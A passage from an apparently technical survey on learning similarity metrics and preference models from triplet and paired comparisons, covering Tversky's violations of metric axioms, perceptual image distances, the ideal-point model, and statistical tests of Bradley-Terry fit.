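They also give what they describe as the first guarantees for learning such metrics from triplets. Let B be the greatest length of φ(x), λ the limit on the size of LᵀL and N the number of independently drawn triplets. For the logistic or hinge loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted metric's expected loss on new triplets exceeds that of the best metric within the limit by at most

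(λB² / √N) × (4√6 + 12√(2 ln(2/δ)))

With d ordinary features, this means that about d² triplets are enough, which matches the number of entries in M. A second theorem favours metrics that depend on only a few directions. If the longer lists hold about d² squares and products but only k of them matter, about k² triplets are enough, rather than d⁴. (Both figures leave out logarithmic factors.)

The bound is too loose for deciding how many answers to collect. With 10,000 triplets, B = λ = 1 and 95% confidence, it allows an excess loss of 0.42, while random guessing has a logistic loss of 0.69. In a noise-free simulation by Tatli and colleagues, about 1,000 triplets gave 70% accuracy when the true metric had two dimensions, and about 5,000 did when it had ten. The bound also limits only how much worse the fitted metric is than the best metric of the same kind, which may itself predict people's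 answers badly.

The choice of kernel therefore matters. Tatli and colleagues tried several on Food-100, a set of 100 food photographs with about 190,000 answers from Mechanical Turk workers. A Gaussian kernel, under which the similarity of two items decreases smoothly as the distance between them grows, did best. The researchers recommend choosing the kernel by testing on held-out triplets, since the right one cannot be determined from the theory.

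### Scoring image distances by likelihood

Engineers who compress or restore images need a distance that matches how people judge similarity. They show people a reference image and two distorted versions, and ask which version is closer to the reference. The largest such data set, BAPPS, has about 187,000 triplets of small image patches. Richard Zhang and colleagues released it in 2018 together with LPIPS, a distance that compares images using the features of a network trained to classify photographs. LPIPS resembles a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal weight matrix, because the learner keeps the network's features fixed and fits a weight for each.

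Researchers usually score these distances by agreement, the average share of people who chose the image that the distance puts closer to the reference. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, object that this discards information about how divided people were. Suppose three of five people choose the first image. A model that gives that image a probability of 0.60 and a model that gives it 0.95 both get an agreement of 60%, but the first gives the 3–2 split a probability of 0.35 and the second gives it 0.02.

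Hepburn and colleagues therefore estimate a probability for every pair of distances. They calculate the distances from the reference to the two distorted images, rescale them to spread evenly between 0 and 1, and average people's answers over triplets with similar pairs of distances. This gives a smooth function P(d₀, d₁) with no assumption about the link. If n of m people choose an image to which the function gives probability P, the likelihood of that count is

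m! / (n! (m − n)!) × Pⁿ (1 − P)ᵐ⁻ⁿ

The score is the average negative log of this likelihood, so lower is better. The method works when triplets have different numbers of answers, but it needs enough triplets to cover all combinations of distances.

The table gives results for BAPPS test images, each with five answers. "Euclidean" compares pixels directly, SSIM is a hand-designed measure of image structure, and PIM uses a network trained on neighbouring video frames. The last column gives the score each distance would get if people's answers followed its fitted probabilities.

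| Distance | Agreement | Negative log-likelihood | Expected if the probabilities were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.9% | 1.889 | 1.480 |
| SSIM | 63.2% | 1.867 | 1.476 |
| PIM | 69.7% | 1.522 | 1.376 |
| LPIPS | 68.9% | 1.490 | 1.361 |

PIM has the higher agreement, but LPIPS has the better likelihood, perhaps partly because it was trained on BAPPS. The last two columns differ for every distance, so even for LPIPS the answers are less probable than they should be. Either people respond to something that the two distances leave out, or the probabilities learned from the training images do not carry over to the test images.

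### Preferences as distance from an ideal

In the *ideal-point model*, each person has a perfect item, represented by a point u in feature space, and prefers whichever option is nearer to u. A preference comparison is then a triplet comparison whose reference item is hidden. The model is also a special case of a single-score model, with s(x) = −d²(u, x), so one person's preferences cannot form a cycle.

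Unlike a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this score can be best at a moderate amount of a feature. If someone prefers two spoonfuls of sugar to four, their ideal is below three, and if they also prefer two to one, it is above one and a half. With more features, each answer puts the ideal on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the options. Massimino and Davenport (2018) prove in *As you like it* that for randomly placed options and error-free answers, the number of comparisons needed to locate the ideal within a distance ε grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by ε. The options must be suitably spread out, because if they are too close together, all the boundaries pass through nearly the same place, and if they are too far apart, many boundaries miss the region where the ideal could be.

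That result assumes ordinary straight-line distance. Xu and Davenport learn the ideal and a Mahalanobis matrix M together from one person's preferences. For options x and y, the difference in squared distance from the ideal is

d²(u, x) − d²(u, y) = xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2(x − y)ᵀMu

The term uᵀMu cancels. Given M and the distances, ordinary least squares gives the best u, and substituting that solution removes u from the problem. The learner minimises a hinge loss over M and one distance per option, keeping M positive semidefinite and penalising distances that no single ideal could produce. It then calculates u from the fitted M and distances. It can also alternate between these two steps, which reduced the error in u by up to nearly 60% in simulations with a moderate number of comparisons.

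Error-free preferences can determine M only up to a positive multiple, because doubling M doubles every squared distance and changes no answer. They determine the ideal only if M is positive definite. If a person does not care about colour, no comparison can locate their ideal colour, but the learner can predict their choices without it. Comparisons may also fail to locate the ideal when all the options lie on one side of it. Someone who always takes the sweeter of two drinks might want slightly more sugar than any drink on offer, or far more.

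Requiring M to be positive semidefinite also rules out preference scores that are lowest in the middle. For example, someone who likes coffee hot or iced but never lukewarm has scores like this, so their preferences can't be modeled as closeness to an ideal temperature.

In simulations with 100 options, Xu and Davenport's method recovered the ideal better than two methods that assumed straight-line distance, and was only slightly less accurate when that assumption was true. They also applied it to doctoral admissions at Georgia Tech, using 100 applicants who had received a fellowship, an ordinary offer or a rejection. Each pair of applicants with different outcomes counted as a comparison, giving 3,333 comparisons. The fitted ideal applicant scored 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance exam, though Xu and Davenport would have expected the ideal to be the maximum.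 They point out that large groups of rejected applicants had higher average GRE scores than some fellowship holders, which the model fitted by lowering the ideal score. The committee probably also considered things that were not among the features.

### Learning what matters before learning what is better

A metric fitted to preferences also leaves out differences that people notice but do not currently care about, which becomes a problem when their preferences change. For example, a person may want a robot to keep a full mug well away from a laptop but not care how close an empty one gets. Preferences about empty mugs would not teach the robot that distance from the laptop matters when the mug is full.

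Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore ask about similarity first. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two most alike. There is no fixed reference, so each of the chosen two serves as the reference once. A network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training minimises

max(0, d²(reference, chosen) − d²(reference, other) + α)

summed over both cases, where d is the straight-line distance between the lists and α is a margin. With α = 1 this is the hinge loss from above. The learner then freezes φ and fits a Bradley-Terry reward on top of it, separately for each person or task.

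Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people in a small grid world and with a simulated seven-joint arm, whose movements take 2,037 numbers to describe. Only four features mattered in each, such as the distance to the laptop. They compared SIRL with these ways of obtaining φ:

- training a network to compress and reconstruct movements, without human answers;
- training on the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all features equally;
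- training on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards;
- leaving the network at its random starting values.

The methods that used human answers all received the same number. With 1,000 answers, SIRL predicted the four features best in both settings, and rewards built on it were the most accurate for 20 new preferences. With 100 answers, it did no better than chance on the arm unless it started from the reconstruction network. The random network often beat the networks trained on preferences, which suggests that preference training had learned misleading correlations. However, SIRL had an advantage because the simulated people judged similarity by straight-line distance in the four true features, which matches the model's assumption exactly.

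Ten real people, most with a technical background, then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm, and only two features mattered. Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with the random network, the best realistic alternative in the simulations. SIRL predicted the features about twice as well. It also gave more accurate rewards (p = 0.025), including for people whose similarity answers it had not used (p = 0.043), but the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations.

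The experimenters told participants which two features mattered, so the study does not show that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has named. Some participants also found it hard to weigh the two features against each other when judging similarity. If their weighting depended on the task they had in mind, their answers would not reflect a single distance shared by all tasks.

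## When similarity judgments can be explained by a distance

The distances a learner fits satisfy the rules of a metric even when the human judgments used to fit them do not. Violations of symmetry can be detected in data that record only which item is closer, but testing the triangle inequality on such data requires a further assumption.

### Identical items

Under *minimality*, as psychologists call it, every item is at distance zero from itself and no other item is nearer, so all items should be equally similar to themselves. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) cites results that conflict with this. When people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same or different, the rate of correct answers varies by stimulus. In some recognition experiments, people also identify an object as a different object more often than as itself.

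These results are evidence against minimality only if the rate at which people answer "same", or identify an item correctly, measures similarity. A letter that is hard to read would get fewer correct answers even if its distance from itself were zero. Tversky called minimality only "somewhat problematic". Triplet comparisons rarely test it, because experimenters have little reason to ask whether a husky is more like itself or more like a wolf.

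### The direction of a comparison

The evidence against symmetry is stronger. Tversky noticed that people do not choose the subject and referent of a similarity statement at random. They say that an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse.

He tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, in each of which one country was more prominent than the other. One group of 69 students confirmed which countries were more prominent. Another 69 chose which order they preferred for stating the similarity, and for every pair most of them made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

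Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country was the subject (p < 0.01). Two groups of 23 judged difference instead, and they judged the prominent country to differ more from the less prominent one than the other way round.

Tversky's explanation is that people focus on the subject, so the subject's distinctive features reduce the similarity more than the referent's do. If the students could think of more distinctive features for China than for North Korea, they would have rated the similarity lower when China was the subject. By the same explanation, judgments should be symmetric when the items are equally prominent or when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are these two to each other?"

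The asymmetry in the country ratings was modest. Tversky gave each student a score, the average rating with a prominent referent minus the average with a prominent subject. His test statistic implies a mean score of about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. Some of that variation is noise, because no student rated the same pair in both directions.

Asymmetry also appears when people do not have to interpret a sentence. In an experiment by Tversky and Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two block letters for about a millisecond each and indicated whether they were identical. One letter, known in advance, was the standard. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time if the fuller letter was the standard and 12.4% if the simpler one was. Eleanor Rosch fixed one stimulus on a board and asked people to place another at a suitable distance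 from it. They put an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than a pure red to a fixed off-red.

Older data on Morse code, from 598 people, are harder to interpret. In 336 of 555 pairs of signals of different lengths, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first; in 181, they did so more often when the longer one came first. Tversky had no independent way to tell which signal was the subject of the comparison, so some other effect of order could explain the difference. He also thought symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

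### What a fitted distance does with an asymmetric pair

A distance model assigns one number to each pair, regardless of direction. If people rate the dissimilarity of A to B as 4 and of B to A as 6, a least-squares fit to equal numbers of ratings in each direction gives 5. If three quarters of the ratings are of A to B, it gives 4.5. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions doesn't correct the error in either direction.

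With triplet comparisons, the asymmetry can disappear altogether. Let g(x) be the effect of item x's prominence, and suppose that the dissimilarity of x to the reference r is

D(r, x) = m(r, x) + g(x) − g(r)

where m is symmetric. A prominent subject raises the dissimilarity and a prominent referent lowers it, as with the countries. But a triplet comparison asks about two items with the same reference, so −g(r) applies to both and cancels. Replacing it with +g(r) changes no answer, and m(r, x) + g(x) + g(r) is symmetric. A learner can therefore fit the answers perfectly with symmetric distances that place prominent items farther from everything else. Tversky's own model takes this form when the contributions of separate features simply add up.

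Triplet comparisons do reveal an asymmetry if the reference changes what people pay attention to. Someone might judge similarity by looks when the reference is the husky and by suitability as a pet when it is the poodle, which can produce the cycle among husky, wolf and poodle described earlier. A learner fits these answers as it fits a preference cycle, so if the three questions have different numbers of answers, it fits the most frequently answered question best.

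### The added constant

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. In 1977, Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems greater than the sum of the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia.

He presented this as a reason for doubt, not a refutation, because the order of dissimilarities alone cannot contradict the triangle inequality. Suppose the dissimilarities are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 5 for Jamaica and Russia. These violate the inequality because 1 + 1 is less than 5. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it because 4 + 4 = 8, and the pairs stay in the same order. In general, adding c to every dissimilarity between different items adds 2c to the route through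 a third item but only c to the direct route. A large enough c therefore removes every violation in a finite set of items.

Even exact comparison probabilities may not show whether the triangle inequality fails. If the probability of picking the wolf over the poodle depends on d(husky, poodle) minus d(husky, wolf), a constant added to both distances cancels. Data can contradict the triangle inequality only if they also fix the zero point of the distance scale, so that ratios of distances are meaningful.

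Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, fixed the zero point by assuming a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, under which similarity is exp(−distance). The triangle inequality then becomes

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C)

They recruited 431 people online and used 40 sets of three items, such as razor, knife and fork, chosen so that two pairs would seem similar and the third would not. People rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 9, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They concluded that people can violate the inequality. For example, ratings of 8, 8 and 2 become 0.875, 0.875 and 0.125, and the product of the first two is 0.77, far above 0.125.

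This conclusion depends on treating the top rating as a distance of zero. If a 9 meant a similarity of 0.16 and the other similarities were scaled down in proportion, the same three ratings would satisfy the inequality. Multiplying every similarity by a fixed number adds a constant to every distance, which is the same repair as before. Yearsley and colleagues also note that replacing Shepard's law with a Gaussian one gives a weaker inequality, which some of the violating ratings might satisfy.

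### Segmental additivity

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, made the triangle inequality testable with a different assumption, *segmental additivity*. Under this assumption, if w lies on a direct path between x and z, then d(x, z) = d(x, w) + d(w, z). This rules out adding a constant to every distance. If the two parts are 1 each and the whole is 2, adding 3 to each distance gives a whole of 5, but the parts now sum to 8.

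Together, the two assumptions restrict the order of the distances. Suppose drawings of house plants vary in height and in the width of the pot:

- x is short, with a narrow pot;
- y is tall, with a narrow pot;
- z is tall, with a wide pot;
- w is halfway between x and z in both height and width.

Then

d(x, w) + d(w, z) = d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

So d(x, w) > d(x, y) and d(w, z) > d(y, z) cannot both be true. But someone could easily judge that both are, because x and y have the same pot and y and z have the same height, while w doesn't match x or z on any feature.

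Tversky and Gati predicted that objects that differ in two attributes would seem more dissimilar than the two assumptions allow, given how dissimilar objects seem when they differ in only one. They called this the coincidence hypothesis. Their studies of house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms all supported it. The tasks included classification, inference and recognition as well as direct judgments of similarity. The attributes were *separable*, meaning that people can readily attend to one at a time, and the size of the effect depended on how separable they were.

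The result shows that at least one of the assumptions is false for such attributes, but not which one. The table gives two sets of distances between the plants, and both sets put the pairs in the same order.

| Pair | Distance | Square root of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 | 1.41 |
| y and z | 2 | 1.41 |
| x and w | 4 | 2.00 |
| w and z | 4 | 2.00 |
| x and z | 8 | 2.83 |

The distances in the middle column are additive along the path through w (4 + 4 = 8), but they violate the triangle inequality because 2 + 2 is less than 8. Their square roots satisfy the triangle inequality (1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83), but they are not additive along the path through w because 2 + 2 is more than 2.83. Taking square roots preserves the order of the distances, so we cannot distinguish the two sets using only judgments of which pair is closer.

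A metric could therefore still explain the judgments, but a Mahalanobis distance based on height and width could not. Under any such distance, w lies on the straight line between x and z, so the distance from x to z equals the distance from x to w plus the distance from w to z. A map fitted only to people's answers can place w off that line, so its distances don't have to add up this way.

In *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*, Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013) describe Tversky and Gati's experiments as showing violations of the triangle inequality. Tversky and Gati themselves concluded only that the triangle inequality and additivity cannot both hold. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that a metric without additivity is possible, but their argument against it relies on experiments in which people estimated probabilities, which are weak evidence about similarity.

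### Metric, Euclidean and low-dimensional

Dissimilarities can satisfy every rule of a metric and still not fit on a map with straight-line distances. To check, let D be the table of squared dissimilarities, and let Q be the matrix that subtracts the average. The matrix

C = −½ QDQ

then contains the inner products that the items would have as points, measured from their centre. If the dissimilarities are straight-line (Euclidean) distances, C has no negative eigenvalues, and the number of positive ones is the number of dimensions the points need. A negative eigenvalue means that no arrangement of points reproduces the dissimilarities, however many dimensions it has.

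| Dissimilarities | Metric? | Eigenvalues of C | Map with straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three items: 1, 1 and 5 | No | 12.5, 0, −3.5 | Impossible |
| Four items: one is 1 from each of the others, which are 2 from each other | Yes | 2, 2, 0, −0.25 | Impossible |
| Four items, all 1 apart | Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Needs three dimensions |

In the second row, the central item would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of other items at once. In the third row, the distances are valid, but a flat map cannot show them.

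Detecting a negative eigenvalue requires data on the size of the dissimilarities, not just their order. Adding c to every squared dissimilarity between different items keeps the order and raises every eigenvalue by c/2, except one that is always zero. In the second row, adding 0.5 is enough to put the central item in the middle of a triangle. With enough dimensions, straight-line distances can therefore reproduce any ordering of symmetric dissimilarities. A two-dimensional map may fit triplet comparisons poorly only because it has too few dimensions.

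People's similarity judgments can also fail to fit a coordinate model without breaking any rule of a metric. In *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky asked 244 students about forms and figures, and found that giving both items the same value on a new attribute made them seem more similar. In a coordinate model, adding a shared value leaves the distance between the items unchanged.

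### One ambiguous face

Most of Tversky's examples involve knowledge about the world, so simple visual judgments might follow the rules of a distance better. In *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements* (2006), Laub, Macke and colleagues tried to make similarity judgments of faces break these rules by adding a single ambiguous face.

The researchers used 20 greyscale images of faces. In earlier studies, people had consistently classified eight of the faces as male and eight as female. Three others were women whom people had labelled male about half the time, and the last was an average of the whole face database. Participants first looked at all 20 together to see how much the faces varied, and were told to use the entire rating scale. They then saw each of the 190 pairs four times, for four seconds each time, and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged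 each person's four ratings of a pair but did not combine ratings across people, because different people might attend to different features.

For each of the three people whose results they report, Laub and colleagues selected a set of unambiguous faces whose dissimilarities were close to Euclidean, with almost no negative eigenvalues. When they added one ambiguous face, clear negative eigenvalues appeared for all three people. For the first person, the new face also broke the triangle inequality in several cases. The researchers suggest that people see such a face differently depending on what they compare it with, much as a well-known drawing can look like a young woman or an old one. Each view weights the features differently, so no single set of distances fits all the ratings.

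The experiment does not show that ambiguity was the cause. The researchers chose the first set because it was nearly Euclidean, so adding almost any face could have made it less Euclidean. Adding a new, unambiguous face would have been a better control. The violations of the triangle inequality also depend on which dissimilarity a rating of 5 stands for, since ratings have no natural zero. Laub and colleagues themselves point out that negative eigenvalues do not prove that dissimilarities are non-metric. The analysis did not test symmetry, because it used one rating per pair regardless of order.

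### Tests that use only the majority answer

In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) assume only that x is closer than y to the reference if people pick x as more similar to it more than half the time. They do not use ratings or noise models. The size of the majority does not matter, and its relation to the distances can differ between questions.

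For three items x, y and z, let R₁ be the probability that people judge x closer to y than to z, R₂ that they judge y closer to z than to x, and R₃ that they judge z closer to x than to y. Leaving ties aside, a symmetric distance can explain the three majority judgments unless all three probabilities are above one half or all three are below it. If a symmetric distance can explain them, so can a metric. Replacing each distance u between different items with 1 + u/(1 + u) keeps the order and puts every distance between 1 and 2, so the triangle inequality holds. Even if every three items pass this test, there may be no symmetric distance for the whole set, because a contradiction can involve four or more items.

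The true probabilities are unknown, so Victor and colleagues estimate them with a Bayesian method. They start from a prior, a distribution of plausible probabilities fitted to the whole data set, and update it with the answers to each question. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the resulting probabilities that R₁, R₂ and R₃ are below one half. The probability that the three items are compatible with symmetry is

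1 − b₁b₂b₃ − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)

Without any answers, every b is one half and the probability of compatibility is 0.75. Now suppose the prior is flat and each question has six answers. If five of the six answers to every question point the same way around the cycle, each b is 0.0625 and the probability falls to 0.18. If the answers to one of the questions instead split five to one the other way, the probability rises to 0.94. The symmetry index is the average logarithm of this probability over all sets of three items. It is −0.29 with no data and approaches zero when the answers clearly fit a symmetric distance.

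Similar indices test whether the items fit on a tree. In an *ultrametric* tree, the distance between two items is the height of the branching point where they join, so among any three items the two largest distances are equal. That equality requires some choice probabilities to be exactly one half, which data can never prove. The index therefore measures how quickly compatibility rises when the prior allows a small share of exact ties. Values above zero favour an ultrametric tree.

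In an *additive tree*, the distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches. Sattath and Tversky's *Additive Similarity Trees* describes this model as less restrictive than the ultrametric. Items on a straight line also fit an additive tree. Leaving ties aside, if z is farther from c than from either a or b, then a and b cannot be the farthest-apart pair among a, b and c. The corners of a square violate this condition, although their distances form a metric. The additive-tree index is −0.41 with no data, and again approaches zero when the answers fit.

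Victor and colleagues applied the indices to three visual domains:

- Textures: four people judged 25 patterns of black and white squares, in which neighbouring squares matched more or less often along the rows or the columns.
- Faces: two people judged 24 photographs, two each of 12 individuals in three age groups.
- Brightness: three people judged 16 grey discs, with eight levels of luminance and a black or white surround.

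For textures and faces, people ranked eight items by similarity to a reference, which gave about six or seven answers per question. For brightness, they picked the odd one out of three discs.

| Domain | Symmetry index | Ultrametric index | Additive-tree index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | −0.29 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Textures | Usually above −0.1 | Typically −0.25 or lower | Above the no-data value |
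| Faces | Usually above −0.1 | Below 0 overall, above 0 within each age group | Close to the no-data value |
| Brightness | Close to 0 | Below 0 | Above −0.17 for the full set |

Faces within an age group best matched an ultrametric tree. Textures that varied only along the rows, or only along the columns, fitted an additive tree better than sets that combined the two. People judged strong row patterns and strong column patterns to be fairly similar, so the distance between them was shorter than the path through the random texture. Judgments of discs with the same surround were compatible with a single brightness scale. When the surrounds differed, the additive-tree index ranged from −0.26 to −0.17 for one person and from −0.08 to −0.03 for another.

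The brightness data could not have shown an asymmetry. When people pick the odd one out, they judge x closer to y than to z if they pick z more often than y. In a cycle, they would pick z more often than y, x more often than z, and y more often than x, which is impossible. The texture and face results do test for asymmetry, but they come from only four people, one of them an author. They also cannot rule out asymmetries like those in the country ratings, because the effect of prominence can cancel in triplet comparisons.

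The indices measure how far the answers move the estimates from the prior, so they are comparable only between data sets with similar numbers of items and answers. They also depend on which questions people answer. A set of three items provides no information for the symmetry index unless people have answered at least two of the three questions about it. With 100 items and 10,000 different questions drawn at random, only about 4% of the questions share their three items with another question in the sample. A learner who wants to test symmetry should therefore choose some sets of three items and ask all three questions about each. In simulations by Victor and colleagues, asking each question twice gave the most information about symmetry per answer.

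## Statistical tests of whether a single score fits

Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. Observed proportions contain sampling noise, so their loop sums are almost never exactly zero, even when the model is right. A statistical test shows whether the misfit is larger than noise alone would plausibly produce.

### Comparing observed and fitted proportions

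In the earlier example, people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. If these proportions come from 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70. The maximum-likelihood fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.42, 0 and −0.42, which match these totals.

| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.603 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.603 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.697 |

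The *likelihood-ratio test* compares this fit with a model that gives each pair its own probability, unrelated to the others. The second model reproduces the observed proportions exactly, so it always has the lowest possible loss. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two total losses:

G² = 2 Σ n(i, j) KL(f(i, j) ‖ q(i, j))

Here f is the observed proportion, q is the fitted probability and n is the number of comparisons. The three KL divergences add up to 0.0622, so G² = 2 × 100 × 0.0622 = 12.4.

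If the Bradley-Terry model is right and there are enough comparisons, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of free scores, here 3 − 2 = 1. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and 12.4 about once in 2,400 times, so we reject the model.

With 10 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, G² is only 1.2. The misfit is the same size, but noise alone would produce a G² at least this large 27% of the time, so we cannot reject the model. If the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, the test has about a 20% chance of detecting the misfit with 10 comparisons per pair and a 94% chance with 100. An 80% chance requires about 63 comparisons per pair.

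The loop sum gives almost the same result. The sampling variance of an observed log-odds is about 1/(n f(1 − f)), and the variances add around the loop. With 100 comparisons per pair, the loop sum of 1.29 has a standard error of 0.37, so it is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

Detecting a small misfit takes far more data. If people chose A over C 83% of the time instead of the 84.5% that the model requires, a test would need about 11,000 comparisons per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test on a very large data set may reject a model whose errors are too small to matter, so it helps to also look at how far the fitted proportions are from the observed ones.

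The test also assumes independent answers. Suppose 10 people each judged every pair ten times and always repeated their first answer. The 100 answers about each pair would then contain only as much information as 10, and G² should be 1.2 rather than 12.4. Treating the repeated answers as independent would cause many false rejections.

When most pairs have only a few comparisons, the chi-square approximation can be inaccurate. A learner can instead simulate many data sets from the fitted scores, with the same number of comparisons per pair, and refit the model to each. An approximate p-value is the proportion of simulated G² values at least as large as the observed one.

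Some likelihood-ratio tests assume that the Bradley-Terry model fits and test a hypothesis about its scores. *High-dimensional Wilks phenomena in the Bradley-Terry model* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2012) tests whether several options have equal scores. In the 2008–09 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA), it found no significant difference among the middle nine teams of the eastern conference (p = 0.77), but a large one among the middle nine of the western conference. Neither result shows whether the model fits. In the earlier 70% cycle, for example, all three options get the same score if each pair is compared equally often, so a test of equal scores finds no difference. The model still fits badly, with a G² of 49 for 100 comparisons per pair.

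### Counting circular triads

An older test, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, counts the *circular triads*, meaning the sets of three options whose results form a cycle. If there are no ties and people compare every pair once, the count depends only on each option's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so

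circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2

With ten options there are 120 triples, and about 30 of them would be circular if people chose at random. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a number that depends on the scores. For example, three options with scores spaced 1 apart form a cycle only 13% of the time. The threshold for too many circular triples therefore has to depend on the scores.

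When people compare each pair many times, the test uses only the majority result for each pair and ignores the size of that majority. It therefore cannot detect the misfit in the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example, where the majorities form no cycle.

### Residual tests for graded answers

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more powerful tests for graded answers, such as a rating of how much better one option is. They assume that each answer is a fixed mean for the pair plus noise, and that the noise has the same variance σ² for every pair. If a single score fits, each mean is the difference between two scores. Their basic statistic is

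R = Σ n(i, j) (ȳ(i, j) − (ŝ(i) − ŝ(j)))²

where ȳ is the average answer for a pair and ŝ are the least-squares scores. R is the weighted sum of squares of the cyclic component in the Hodge decomposition. If the noise is normally distributed and a single score fits, R/σ² follows a chi-square distribution. With K options and a connected comparison graph, its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus (K − 1). The spread of repeated answers about the same pair provides an estimate of σ².

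In one simulation, Singh and Davidov used 30 options, 10 comparisons of each of the 435 pairs, and two overlapping cycles that involved only four of the options. The residual test detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the Kendall-Smith count and 50% for a version of the count that uses the graded answers. The residual test does better because it combines small discrepancies from all the pairs, while the counts first classify each triple as cyclic or not cyclic.

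The basic test can perform poorly when some pairs are compared far more often than others. In another simulation with 30 options, most pairs had only two or three comparisons, and the three pairs that formed a cycle had 20 each. The basic test detected the cycle 11% of the time. The rate rose to 68% when Singh and Davidov summed only the residuals of pairs with at least 10 comparisons, because this excluded hundreds of noisy residuals from other pairs. A learner should choose such a cutoff from the number of comparisons, before looking at the answers, because choosing it to make the statistic large would cause false rejections.

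A small number of cycles also becomes harder to detect as options are added, because the total noise grows. With K options and m comparisons of every pair, noise makes the sum of squared residuals vary by about Kσ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single comparison. Singh and Davidov show that if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of options, their general test eventually cannot detect them.

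Testing only a suspicious group of options can help. Singh and Davidov simulated a group of six suspect options among 30 to 200, with at most one comparison per pair. When half the pairs had a comparison, the test detected the misfit in 42% to 55% of runs, depending on the number of options. When only a third of the pairs had one, it detected the misfit in 31% to 43%. The method estimates σ² from the other options because single comparisons of the suspect options cannot provide it. It also requires knowing in advance which options are suspect, and Singh and Davidov consider finding them a hard problem in itself.

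The basic test rejected a single score in all nine NBA seasons tested between 2015–16 and 2024–25. The p-value was 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the other eight seasons. The test assumes that the results between two teams vary around one fixed mean, so injuries, trades or an uneven split of home games could also contribute to the rejections.

Singh and Davidov then looked for the teams responsible by searching for cycles in the win rates. About half of the teams they classed as cyclic in one season were also classed as cyclic in the next, compared with 39% of the other teams. Teams play fewer than three games against each opponent on average, so many of these cycles could be due to chance. The overall rejections are therefore better evidence of misfit than the list of cyclic teams.

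For binary answers, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing ȳ with the observed proportion and the score difference with the fitted Bradley-Terry probability. They report that this worked in preliminary experiments, but they do not find it fully satisfactory because it does not account for the answers being binary. The variance of a binary answer depends on its probability, so a residual of 0.10 is stronger evidence of misfit when the fitted probability is 0.95 than when it is 0.50. Pearson's chi-square statistic, a standard alternative, divides each squared residual by the fitted variance. For the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example with 100 comparisons per pair, Pearson's statistic is 12.4, the same as G².

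### The smallest misfit a test can detect

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how large a misfit must be before any test can detect it reliably. They measure misfit by a *separation distance*, ε. They square the difference between each true comparison probability and the corresponding probability in the nearest Bradley-Terry model, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by n, the number of options. When people compare every pair, an ε of 0.05 means the nearest model's probabilities are typically off by about 5 percentage points.

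The distance to the nearest model is awkward to compute, so the test uses a quantity that stays within constant factors of it. This quantity is based on a marker that moves between options. At each step, someone compares the marker's current option with another chosen at random, and the marker moves if the other option wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the marker spends time on each option in proportion to that option's strength, and it moves from A to B exactly as often as from B to A.

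In the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example, the marker spends 48% of its time on A, 30% on B and 22% on C, but its moves between each pair do not balance. It moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A more often than in the opposite directions. Makur and Singh's statistic estimates the sum of the squared imbalances over all pairs, and the test rejects the model if the estimate is too large.

Estimating these squares requires at least two comparisons per pair. If A wins with probability p, two independent answers both favour A with probability p², but a single answer provides no separate estimate of p². The test therefore leaves out pairs with only one comparison.

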